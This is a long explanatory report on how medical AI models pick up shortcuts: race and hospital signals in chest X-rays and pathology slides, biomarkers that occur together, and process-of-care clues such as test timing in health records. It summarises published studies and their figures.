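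Tests of newer uses rarely show whether errors come from shortcuts or from a shortage of examples. In *Human expertise or artificial intelligence*, a prospective study of 20 nail disorders, AI programs correctly classified 13.9% of the tumours and dermatologists 74.5%. On the other disorders, the programs correctly classified 52.3% and the dermatologists 85.0%. Nail tumours are uncommon, so a shortage of examples is the likelier cause, but the study included only nine, two of them malignant.

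Smartphone results are similarly uneven. A 2023 study, *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Artificial Intelligence Application for Classification of Melanomas*, found a sensitivity of 88% for melanoma (confidence interval 71% to 96%) and 52% for seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless growths common in older people. Marks on the skin don't appear to explain either weakness, but only paired pictures like those in the ink study could rule that out.

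## Can models read a patient's race, sex or age from an image, and does this affect diagnosis?

Cropping the ink out of skin photographs eliminated the false alarms the ink had caused. Information about the patient is much harder to remove, because networks can detect it in almost every part of a medical image.

### How well networks predict race

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict a patient's self-reported race from an image alone. Radiologists had widely assumed this was almost impossible. The researchers treat race as a social category and note that there is more genetic variation within races than between them.

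The chest X-rays came from Boston, Stanford and Emory University in Atlanta, and covered about 209,000 patients. The networks had to distinguish Asian, Black and White patients. The researchers left out groups too small to analyse, such as Native American patients. They also left out Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded that category in different ways. For the other types of image, the networks only had to distinguish Black from White patients.

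| Images | AUROC, new patients from the same source | AUROC, other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.91 | – |
| Hand X-rays | 0.87 or 0.91 (the paper gives both) | – |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | – |

The networks probably did not rely on features specific to one hospital, such as its side markers, because they also scored high at other hospitals. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reached only 0.66, but it used just 1,296 chest X-rays and a different training method.

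Gichoya and colleagues then tested several possible explanations:

- **Body size.** Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55.
- **Disease.** The recorded diagnoses reached 0.61 in Boston and 0.57 at Stanford. The image network still scored between 0.91 and 0.95 on X-rays with no abnormal findings.
- **Breast density.** This reached 0.54 on its own and 0.61 combined with age, compared with 0.81 for the mammograms themselves.
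- **Bone density.** After the researchers clipped the brightest pixels, where dense bone appears, the networks still identified Black patients with AUROCs of about 0.95. Some bone may have remained visible.
- **Several traits together.** Age, sex, disease and body size combined reached 0.65 at most.

When the researchers trained a network on Boston data with equal disease rates in each group, its AUROC for race was only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which could explain some of the drop, but disease may contribute more to race prediction than the other tests suggest.

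Networks could also predict race from badly degraded images. They did better than chance on X-rays shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, and scored 0.74 to 0.80 on noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones. In one test, the researchers filtered out everything except fine texture, until the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, but the networks still predicted race well. In most cases, predictions from a ninth of the image were almost as accurate as those from the whole image.

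### Where the signal comes from

Gichoya and colleagues could not identify the features that let models recognize a patient's race. Burns and colleagues, in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race* (2023), investigated whether the signal lies in the shades of grey instead of the anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that Burns and colleagues found a model can identify race from a histogram, which counts the pixels at each brightness but does not record where they are.

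Brightness depends on the equipment as well as on the patient's body. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the way staff take an X-ray contributes to the signal models use to recognize race, and that the projection (front to back or back to front) was a major factor. Gichoya and colleagues had presumed that staff in Boston and at Stanford imaged patients in the same way whatever their race.

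The projection often reflects how ill a patient was, so a network that predicts race may partly be detecting differences in illness or care. This can't be the full explanation, because Gichoya and colleagues also found that networks trained on images from a single machine or location predicted race well. Still, Lotter reduced a racial gap in missed disease by choosing a separate decision threshold for each projection, without changing the information about race encoded in the network.

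### Present, encoded and used

These experiments show that medical images contain information about race. Whether a disease model *encodes* this information in its internal features is a separate question, and whether it *uses* the information to reach a diagnosis is another.

Researchers can show that images contain information about a patient's race, sex or age by training a network to predict the trait and testing it on new patients. They usually show that a disease model encodes the trait by training a probe on the model's features, but they should also run the same probe on a network that was not trained to detect the disease. To show that the model uses the trait, they have to change or remove that information and see whether the diagnoses change, or test the model on groups in which the trait no longer predicts disease.

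Whether models can recognise race and whether this affects diagnosis are separate questions. Gichoya and colleagues write that models appear to use their ability to recognise race, but their experiments did not measure differences in diagnosis between groups.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed why a probe alone can mislead. They trained a network to detect disease in Stanford chest X-rays, froze its features and trained a probe to predict race from them. They then repeated this with three other networks. The probe's AUROCs were:

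| Network that supplied the features | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model, trained on all patients | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Disease model, trained on White patients only | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Untrained network with random settings | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

A probe predicted race almost as well from the features of a network never trained on X-rays as from those of the disease model. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that training the model to detect disease made it encode race.

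A model's features may reveal a patient's race perfectly without that information affecting the diagnosis. For example, a network might reduce each X-ray to two numbers and predict disease from their sum, while their difference reveals the patient's sex. If the sum and difference are unrelated, a probe could identify the patient's sex from the two numbers even though sex plays no part in the diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues make the same point with coloured shapes, which the same set of features can sort by colour or, with different weights, by shape.

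They also trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. It detected disease about as well as the ordinary model, and its features separated patients by race and sex mostly along different directions from disease. This suggests that race and sex were not much help in detecting disease. However, the ordinary model's scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) were distributed differently for Black patients. The researchers also warn that their methods could miss weak links.

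### Who gets a false all-clear

Underdiagnosis occurs when a model calls an ill patient healthy. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that chest X-ray models underdiagnosed patients more often if they were female, younger, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the American public programme for people on low incomes. If a hospital used such a model to decide which X-rays need attention, underdiagnosed patients could wait longer for treatment.

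Glocker and colleagues repeated part of this analysis using the same datasets. In Boston, their model wrongly classified 25% of Black patients' abnormal X-rays as clear, compared with 19% of White patients'. At Stanford, the figures were 23% and 20%. The AUROC was nearly the same for both groups.

A model can have the same AUROC in two groups but different error rates if it uses a single threshold for both. Suppose two ill patients in one group score 0.9 and 0.6, and two healthy ones score 0.4 and 0.2. In another group, every score is 0.2 lower. The AUROC is 1.0 in both groups, but with a threshold of 0.5, the model finds both ill patients in the first group and only one in the second.

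To see whether patients' characteristics explained the gaps, the researchers resampled the test sets so that each racial group had similar ages and disease rates. The share of abnormal X-rays wrongly called clear was then 21% for Black patients and 20% for White patients in Boston, and 20% for both at Stanford. Swapping the training hospital had left the original gaps largely unchanged, which also suggests that they came from differences among the test patients rather than from something the model had learned.

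But the gap remained for pleural effusion. In the balanced Boston test set, the model found 80% of cases in Black patients and 85% in White patients. The figures at Stanford were 72% and 78%. Label errors could be responsible. If doctors misdiagnose one group more often than another, balancing the test set can't correct for that.

Comparing groups balanced for age and illness helps explain why a model gives more false all-clears to one of them. The groups aren't balanced in a clinic, though, so the same threshold will still produce more false all-clears in that group, whether or not the model uses race.

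### A correction that doesn't travel

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether models that encode demographic traits more strongly also have larger performance gaps between groups. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, varying the task, demographic trait, training method and settings. The tasks were to detect pleural effusion, pneumothorax and an enlarged heart, and to identify X-rays with no abnormal findings.

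For each model, they measured how well a probe could predict the trait from the model's features. They also measured the fairness gap, meaning the difference between two groups in the rate of the more dangerous error. That rate was the share of cases missed for the three diseases, and the share of ill patients called healthy for "no finding". They compared White with Black patients, men with women, adults under 40 with those over 80, and White men with Black women.

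The gaps were as large as 30 percentage points for age, and models that encoded a trait more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The linear correlation between encoding strength and gap size was 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task, 0.71 for race in pleural effusion and 0.59 for sex in pneumothorax.

This is better evidence of use than a single probe, because the gap varies with the encoding. It still isn't proof, since some other difference between the models could affect both. The researchers also didn't match patients on illness or age when they compared racial groups, so some of the gap could have the same source as the gap Glocker and colleagues reduced by resampling. Brown and colleagues developed a more direct test that deliberately varies how strongly a model encodes a trait.

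Yang and colleagues then tried to remove the gaps. Some methods gave more weight to groups on which the model performed worse. Others used adversarial training, in which a second network tries to predict the patient's race, sex or age from the model's features, and the model is penalised when the second network succeeds. For enlarged hearts, the rate of missed cases in ordinary models differed by 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest patients. The best corrected models closed this gap with a similar AUROC.

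When the researchers made the error rates more equal between groups, the models' calibration became less equal. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk are ill. For "no finding", smaller fairness gaps correlated with larger differences in calibration between groups (−0.85 for age and −0.64 for race).

The researchers also tested the models on five other X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. A model with a high AUROC in Boston usually had a high AUROC elsewhere, but a small fairness gap in Boston often didn't mean a small one elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of task and trait, the models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps at the other sites. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak. For pleural effusion and age, the gaps in Boston and at the other sites were almost perfectly correlated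 (0.98).

The fairness gap changes because moving a model to a new hospital can affect groups differently. One model trained at Stanford misclassified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, that rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, opening a gap of about 3 points that the Stanford results would not have revealed.

A developer who has only the training hospital's data must therefore choose a model without knowing its gaps elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led, on average, to smaller gaps at new sites than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the training hospital. The adversarial methods also did well.

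This result is useful, but its evidence on race is narrow. Only the Boston and Stanford collections record patients' race, so all the external evidence on race for models trained in Boston comes from Stanford. The very small p-values (one is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰) also appear to come from comparing 1,000 resampled averages of the same 42 settings, and so are weak evidence of how the rule would work at other hospitals.

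Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advises hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough, according to MIT. This avoids the problem of transferring a model from another hospital, but a small hospital may have too few patients in each group to measure the gaps between groups.

### Do current foundation models use what they encode?

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a simple probe on a foundation model's features identified patients' sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays better than three radiologists did. The model also had larger underdiagnosis gaps between demographic groups than the radiologists. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) found that race and sex separated patients more clearly in the features of a chest X-ray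 foundation model than in those of a network trained only to detect disease.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether classifiers use patient traits such as race. They trained simple classifiers to detect 10 findings from the features that foundation models produced for 230,697 Boston X-rays. They then estimated the part of the features that a linear formula could predict from a trait, subtracted it, and retrained the classifiers. If the classifiers had relied on that part, their AUROC should fall.

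| Trait | AUROC for predicting the trait | Average fall in AUROC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of these traits to predict and mattered least for diagnosis. Heart failure mattered most, presumably because it causes changes that radiologists also look for, such as fluid in the lungs. Age also had a clear effect (0.012). The strength of the association between a trait and a finding in the hospital's records explained about half of the variation in how much removing the trait affected detection, while the choice of foundation model explained almost none.

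Removing race reduced the difference in AUROC between the best-served and worst-served racial groups only slightly, from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and an irregular heartbeat as well widened it to 0.079.

These results are strong evidence that simple classifiers make little linear use of race, but they don't rule out other uses. After the removal, a more flexible network could still predict race from the features with an AUROC of 0.91, so a more flexible disease classifier might use race too. The main tests also left the foundation models unchanged, but developers often train them further for a particular task.

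Part of the racial gap in AUROC may be due to chance. The difference between the best and worst of four groups is almost always above zero, even if a model performs equally well on all of them, because small groups give noisy results. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, estimated how large a gap chance alone would produce for 117 chest X-ray classifiers built on nine public models. In Boston, the typical racial gap in AUROC was 0.060, and chance alone would produce about 0.046. No racial gap in AUROC was statistically significant within either Boston or Stanford.

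However, false-alarm rates at a shared threshold differed significantly by race for 107 of the 117 classifiers in Boston and 54 at Stanford. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was typically 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the condition in Boston, and 6 at Stanford. For 88 classifiers, a significant difference remained even when the researchers compared patients of similar age at the same hospital whose X-rays had the same projection. Neither a different training method nor racially balanced training data removed the differences.

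Pooling data from several hospitals can exaggerate racial differences, just as it exaggerated the pneumonia detector's accuracy. In pooled data, one pneumothorax classifier wrongly flagged 34% of X-rays from Asian patients without the condition, compared with 11% for Hispanic patients. But all the Hispanic patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so part of this gap could be a difference between hospitals. Hospital differences could also explain part of the racial gaps in AUROC, which were significant for 40 of the 117 classifiers in the pooled data.

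Lotfinia and colleagues note that finding no significant difference doesn't prove equal performance. Their Boston test could reliably detect only fairly large AUROC gaps, of about 0.08 or more. The false-alarm differences also don't show that a model uses race, since illness and other traits differ between groups too.

### Should developers remove demographic information?

The main argument for removing demographic information from a model is that the model should then transfer better to other hospitals. A link between race and disease at one hospital may reflect who gets referred there, and a model that relies on it will make different mistakes elsewhere. Yang and colleagues' results support this argument, since models that encoded less demographic information tended to have smaller gaps between demographic groups at new sites.

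Simple changes to the images can make models encode race a little less. Sutariya and Petersen trained networks on Boston X-rays cropped to a box around the lungs. On Stanford patients, a probe's AUROC for race fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while diagnosis barely changed (0.742 against 0.738). Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUROC for race further, to 0.566, but also lowered the diagnostic AUROC to 0.696. Cropping reduced the average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups at Stanford from 0.078 to 0.068, but slightly increased it in Boston. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reports that randomly altering training images also makes race harder to detect and improves fairness.

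Gichoya and colleagues doubt that "colourblind" models are achievable, because the signal for race is spread through the whole image. They recommend checking models for racial bias and designing them to produce equal outcomes.

There is also the medical objection that some differences between groups are real. Yang and colleagues give sex and breast cancer as an example, and argue that a model should rely on sex only as much as the true causal effect of sex warrants. Race is harder to judge because it may affect disease indirectly, for example through poverty, and that link can vary between places and over time. They leave the decision about how much a model should rely on such attributes to those who deploy it.

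When a disease is more common in one group than another, no correction can give a model that produces false positives both equal error rates and equally reliable flags across the groups. In the Boston data used by Glocker and colleagues, 27% of White patients' X-rays showed pleural effusion, compared with 16% of Black patients'. Suppose a model finds 80% of effusions in both groups and wrongly flags 20% of the X-rays without one. Among 1,000 X-rays from White patients, it flags 216 with an effusion and 146 without, so a flag is correct 60% of the time. Among 1,000 from Black patients, it flags 128 with an effusion and 168 without, so a flag is correct 43% of the time.

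Developers can also equalize error rates by making a model worse for the group it served best, without helping any other group. Yang and colleagues call this "leveling down". A smaller gap is therefore a poor goal by itself, and developers should also report each group's error rates.

Another approach is to adjust the threshold without changing the features. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining each group's threshold before retraining a model, since the groups differed mainly in their thresholds. Separate thresholds for racial groups would require the hospital to record race and use it in diagnosis, which some doctors and patients would reject. Lotter's separate thresholds for each projection avoid this, but they can correct only the part of the gap that comes from how staff took the X-ray.

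## Do pathology models read the tissue or the laboratory that prepared it?

Some of the racial signal in chest X-rays comes from how staff took the picture. Pathology models face a larger version of this problem, because a tissue sample goes through many steps before a pathologist looks at it, and each laboratory does those steps a little differently.

### How a biopsy becomes a digital slide

Laboratory staff first preserve the tissue by freezing it or by fixing it in formalin and setting it in paraffin wax. They cut slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stain them with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then makes a digital image of the glass slide.

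*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) explains how these steps leave traces. Freezing and formalin each alter the tissue in characteristic ways. The colours depend on the stain's recipe and how long the slice sits in it. Scanners differ in calibration, resolution and file compression. The review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* adds slice thickness to the list.

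A slide image is too large for a network to process at once, so developers cut it into small squares called tiles. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, each about an eighth of a millimetre across. They discarded tiles showing only empty glass, which typically left several thousand per slide. A network turns each tile into a list of numbers, and a smaller model combines the lists into one prediction for the whole slide. The stain colours every tile, so developers can't crop it out as they could a side marker on an X-ray.

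### How well a network recognises the hospital

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public collection of more than 20,000 slide images from 24 types of tumour. Many hospitals and tissue banks contributed to it, and many researchers both train and test their models on it.

Howard and colleagues trained networks to identify which site had submitted a slide, for six types of cancer. The average AUROC ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer. The sites also treated different patients, so the networks could in principle have identified the site from differences between patients rather than between laboratories. But a model that used only clinical details, such as age, ancestry and tumour stage, had an average AUROC of 0.623.

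The usual remedy is stain normalisation, which adjusts each image's colours to match a reference. Howard and colleagues tried several methods, including converting the images to greyscale, but models could still recognise the site, with an average AUROC above 0.85 for every method and every cancer. Normalisation mainly changes the average colours and how widely they vary. It has little effect on texture (how each pixel's brightness relates to that of its neighbours), and afterwards the sites still differed more in texture than in colour. Forcing the textures to match could do harm, because texture also carries information about the tumour.

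The researchers then simulated a laboratory trace by adding an artificial staining fault to the slides of 23 of 69 patients from one Pittsburgh hospital. A network trained to identify the altered slides did so perfectly, and its AUROC was still 0.934 after the images were converted to greyscale.

### Keeping each hospital on one side of the split

The traces a laboratory leaves on its slides become a shortcut when hospitals also differ in what the model is meant to predict. In the TCGA breast cancer slides, hospitals differed in every characteristic that Howard and colleagues checked. Only two of the larger sites had disease progression within three years in most of their patients. A network that recognises slides from those two sites can predict a poor outcome without learning anything about tumours.

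In ordinary cross-validation, researchers randomly divide patients into groups that take turns as the test set, so every large hospital ends up with patients in every group. Howard and colleagues proposed preserved-site cross-validation, which puts all of a hospital's patients in the same group, so the model is always tested on hospitals that supplied none of its training slides.

Keeping each hospital's patients in one group can leave the groups unbalanced. If one hospital supplied most of the tumours with a certain mutation, its group will contain most of them too. The researchers therefore used an optimisation method to combine hospitals so that each group had a similar share of patients with the feature. The groups were as balanced as in ordinary cross-validation for 32 of 58 features, and seriously unbalanced for seven, all in colorectal cancer.

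Some of the largest changes in AUROC were:

| Feature | Cancer | Patients shuffled | Hospitals kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Squamous lung | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Progression within three years | Squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| *RNF43* mutation | Colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| *ALK* gene fusion | Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |

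When the researchers split patients at random, regardless of hospital, networks could predict 56 of the 58 features. When they kept each hospital's patients in the same group, 51 of those 56 features had lower AUROCs and 20 were no longer detectable. Across all 58 features, the AUROC fell by an average of 0.069.

A falling score does not prove that the stain was responsible, since patients also differ between hospitals. Some of the mutations were also rare, so their scores are noisy. But the method only slightly lowered the scores for tumour grade (a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look), hormone receptor status and the main types of breast cancer. Pathologists know these features have a visible basis in the tissue, so one would expect this pattern if the network had used signs of the hospital mostly when it had little other information.

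The University of Chicago was the only breast cancer site where most patients had African ancestry. Models trained on shuffled patients mistook its European-ancestry patients for African-ancestry ones more often than models trained without Chicago's slides. The test covered only 20 patients, three of European ancestry, so it is best treated as an illustration.

### Sex, age and race in slides from one laboratory system

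Howard and colleagues suggested studying demographic traits in slide collections stained and scanned at a single centre. Chen, Verma and colleagues have since done this in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), using 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, which stains and scans its slides centrally.

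Their models predicted sex with an average AUROC of 0.828 across 19 organs, excluding the breast and reproductive organs. Across 25 organs, the average was 0.733 for age group and 0.662 for self-reported race. Results varied widely by organ. The AUROC for sex was 0.970 in stomach tissue but only 0.594 in the pancreas. Race was most predictable in skin (0.793), plausibly because of pigment.

Differences in disease between the groups seem to explain little of this result, because the average AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.02 when the researchers compared only patients with similar diagnoses.

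Chen and colleagues' models predicted race from breast tissue with an AUROC of 0.750, whereas Howard and colleagues' network could not predict ancestry at all once they had separated the hospitals. Race and genetic ancestry are different labels, and Chen and colleagues had about 30 times as many labelled breast cases. They also trained and tested within one health system, so some trace of the hospital could remain if its hospitals serve different neighbourhoods and handle tissue differently before it reaches the central laboratory. Chen and colleagues stress that being able to predict a trait does not show that a diagnostic model uses it.

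### Biomarkers that occur together

Many developers want to predict molecular biomarkers, such as gene mutations that guide treatment, from ordinary stained slides, which would be faster and cheaper than a molecular test. When Howard and colleagues kept each hospital's slides entirely in either the training or the test data, models for colorectal cancer could still predict mutations in the *BRAF* gene and microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA.

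Even so, a model may predict *BRAF* mutations without detecting their effects on the tissue. Tumours with *BRAF* mutations often have MSI too, so a model can learn to recognise MSI instead. Keeping the training and test hospitals separate won't expose this, because *BRAF* mutations and MSI tend to occur together everywhere, as collapsed lungs and chest drains do.

Suppose 150 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and 75 of those have a *BRAF* mutation, as do 50 of the other 850. A model that detects only MSI will flag 75 of the 125 mutated tumours (60%) and correctly leave 800 of the 875 others unflagged (91%), for an AUROC of about 0.76. Within either group, however, it makes the same prediction for every patient, so its AUROC is 0.5.

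Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues tested biomarker prediction models for breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer on subgroups of patients, using data from 8,221 patients. According to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026), accuracy often dropped substantially within groups of patients who shared a related biomarker, a tumour grade or a similar number of mutations.

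For some biomarkers, the models scored just over 80%, compared with about 75% for predictions from the pathologist's grade alone, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. Since pathologists already record the grade, the models add about five percentage points in those cases.

The subgroup test can be too strict. If a mutation itself makes tumours look more abnormal, comparing only high-grade tumours removes part of the mutation's real effect. Whether reliance on MSI or grade is a shortcut also depends on how the program is used. It may be acceptable for choosing which tumours to send for molecular testing, a use the Warwick researchers accept, but it would be dangerous in a program that replaces the test, because the patients it gets wrong are those whose biomarkers don't follow the usual pattern.

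### Hospital traces in foundation models

Most new pathology tools start from foundation models trained on huge numbers of unlabelled slides. Developers hoped that the variety of slides would teach these models to ignore differences between laboratories.

Kömen and colleagues tested nine pathology models. Simple probes on the models' features distinguished tiles from two Dutch hospitals almost perfectly and, for most models, identified which of five TCGA sites a tile came from more than 90% of the time. After stain normalisation, accuracy for most models was still above 97% for the Dutch hospitals and above 80% for the TCGA sites.

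The researchers then tested whether such traces could affect a diagnosis. They trained simple classifiers on the models' features to separate tumour from normal tissue in lymph nodes, varying how much of each Dutch hospital's training tissue was cancerous. The test set stayed the same, with all its normal tiles from Radboud and all its tumour tiles from Utrecht.

When the two hospitals had equal shares of tumour tiles in training, accuracy was above 90%. It dropped significantly when 83% of Radboud's training tiles and 17% of Utrecht's were cancerous. When all the tumour tiles came from Radboud and all the normal ones from Utrecht, accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing. Stain normalisation helped, but accuracy in that last case stayed below chance. That case is an extreme test, since a classifier that recognised only the hospital would get every tile wrong. The newer models were somewhat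 more stable than the older ones at intermediate mixtures, even though their features identified the hospital more accurately.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured whether a model's features depend more on the disease or the hospital. For each tile, they found the 50 tiles with the most similar features and divided the number showing the same cancer type by the number from the same hospital. Of ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1 on this "robustness index", at 1.2, meaning that similar tiles shared a cancer type more often than a hospital.

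They also examined the tiles that a nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong. If the hospital made no difference, 20% of the similar tiles that caused the errors would have come from the same hospital as the misclassified tile. For the model Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) turned this work into a public benchmark, PathoROB, which covers 28 tissue classes from 34 medical centres. All 20 models the team tested had weaknesses. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, one model confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue. Aignostics, a company that also worked on the benchmark, has since used it to promote its own foundation model, so other groups' results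 on it carry more weight.

In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) object that PathoROB's version of the index counts only some tiles, and fewer than half for lymph-node slides. For every tile, their own measure compares the distance to similar tissue from another hospital with the distance to different tissue from the same hospital.

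In 13 of 20 models, the disease mattered more than the hospital for the typical tile from a lymph-node slide. The share of tiles for which the hospital mattered more ranged from 9% with GenBio-PathFM to 99% with Hibou-L. A network trained on everyday photographs did better on this measure than 11 of the pathology models, although it was worse at recognising tumours.

### The same tissue on five scanners

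These measures describe features, not diagnoses. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, measured how much a patient's prediction changes with the laboratory. They built models that predict survival in colorectal cancer from the features of eight foundation models, and tested them on 2,875 patients from a clinical trial. A British laboratory had prepared and scanned one slide from each patient's tumour, and a Norwegian laboratory had stained another slide from the same tumour and scanned it on five machines.

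Two images from the same patient led to the same classification 90% to 93% of the time for six of the foundation models, about 86% for Phikon-v2, and about 80% for Hibou-L. Changing the scanner or the laboratory therefore changed the patient's predicted outcome in at least 7% of comparisons.

The researchers then retrained the survival models with a penalty for giving different answers to the same tissue on different scanners. Agreement between scanners rose above 95% for all models except Phikon-v2 and Hibou-L, and survival predictions were at least as accurate as before. On a second task, predicting whether the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the AUROC for Virchow2 rose from 0.64 to 0.73, so the scanner information had been making its predictions less accurate.

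### Models that held up

Foundation models are still an improvement on older networks. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve foundation models with older networks under eleven realistic image disturbances. The foundation models were consistently more robust and generalised better to unfamiliar data, though the largest did no better than mid-sized ones. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, several foundation models performed well despite changes in stain and scanner, particularly when the training set included a few slides with different staining.

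This is compatible with the failures in the lymph-node experiment. A model may perform well on an unfamiliar stain and still use stain as a shortcut if the stain predicts the diagnosis in the training data.

Some biomarker models have also passed tests on outside patients. Howard and colleagues cite models for MSI and *BRAF* mutations in colon cancer that remained accurate in external collections, consistent with their own cross-validation. They also cite a study by Fu and colleagues in which up to 32% of the genetic changes predictable in TCGA breast cancers could not be detected in two outside collections, so at least two-thirds could. Passing such a test shows that a prediction does not depend on one laboratory's stain, but a *BRAF* model may still be detecting only the MSI that often accompanies the mutation.

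## Do models built on health records predict illness or what doctors already suspect?

A tissue slide carries traces of the laboratory that prepared it, but an electronic health record is largely a record of staff decisions. Most entries exist only because a member of staff decided to order, measure or write down something.

A hospital record usually contains the patient's age and sex, readings such as temperature and blood pressure, laboratory results, orders for tests and drugs, notes, and diagnosis codes, which hospitals use mainly for billing. Most entries are timestamped. A test result measures the patient's body. The order for the test, the hour of the order and the time since the previous one are process-of-care variables, which reflect what staff did. They can help predict how a patient will fare, because a doctor who orders an unplanned test has usually noticed something worrying.

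A missing value can be a clue for the same reason. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a model on pneumonia records in which unmeasured levels of blood urea nitrogen (a sign of kidney trouble) were recorded as zero. The model treated zero as a sign of lower risk, probably because doctors had not ordered the test for patients who looked well. A missing temperature can work the same way.

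Even the amount of data in a record can indicate how sick a patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in a high-risk class had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as those in the healthiest class.

### The hour of a blood test

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much process-of-care variables can predict. They studied 272 common laboratory tests in the records of 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals over one year. The outcome was whether the records showed the patient as alive three years after that year ended.

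Whether a patient had a test at all was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Having the test was associated with a higher risk of death for 211 of these tests and a lower risk for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others that doctors tend to order at routine check-ups.

The researchers then compared each test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same type. For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone. The timing was a better predictor than the result for 118 of those tests (68%).

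Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am were less likely to survive than patients with an abnormal count at 4 pm. The survival rate was 85.4% for those with a normal count at 4 am, compared with 93.0% for those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high one. The hour was a worse sign than the abnormal result because doctors mostly see very ill patients in the middle of the night.

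The 68% figure depends heavily on the time between tests. When the researchers used only one test per patient, the hour or day was the best single predictor for 118 of 248 tests, and the test result was the best for 126. Some of the effect of the hour may also be biological, because levels of some substances in the blood rise and fall over the day. The models were also deliberately crude, so the study doesn't show how much timing would add to a model that already included the patient's diseases and drugs. But it is strong evidence that a model trained on raw records has many such clues available.

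### Why asthma seemed to protect against pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could help decide which patients with pneumonia needed a hospital bed. A model would predict each patient's chance of dying, and doctors would treat low-risk patients at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a newer model on 14,199 patients from the project, about 11% of whom had died.

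In the data, asthma patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. Without hospital care, asthma patients have a much higher risk.

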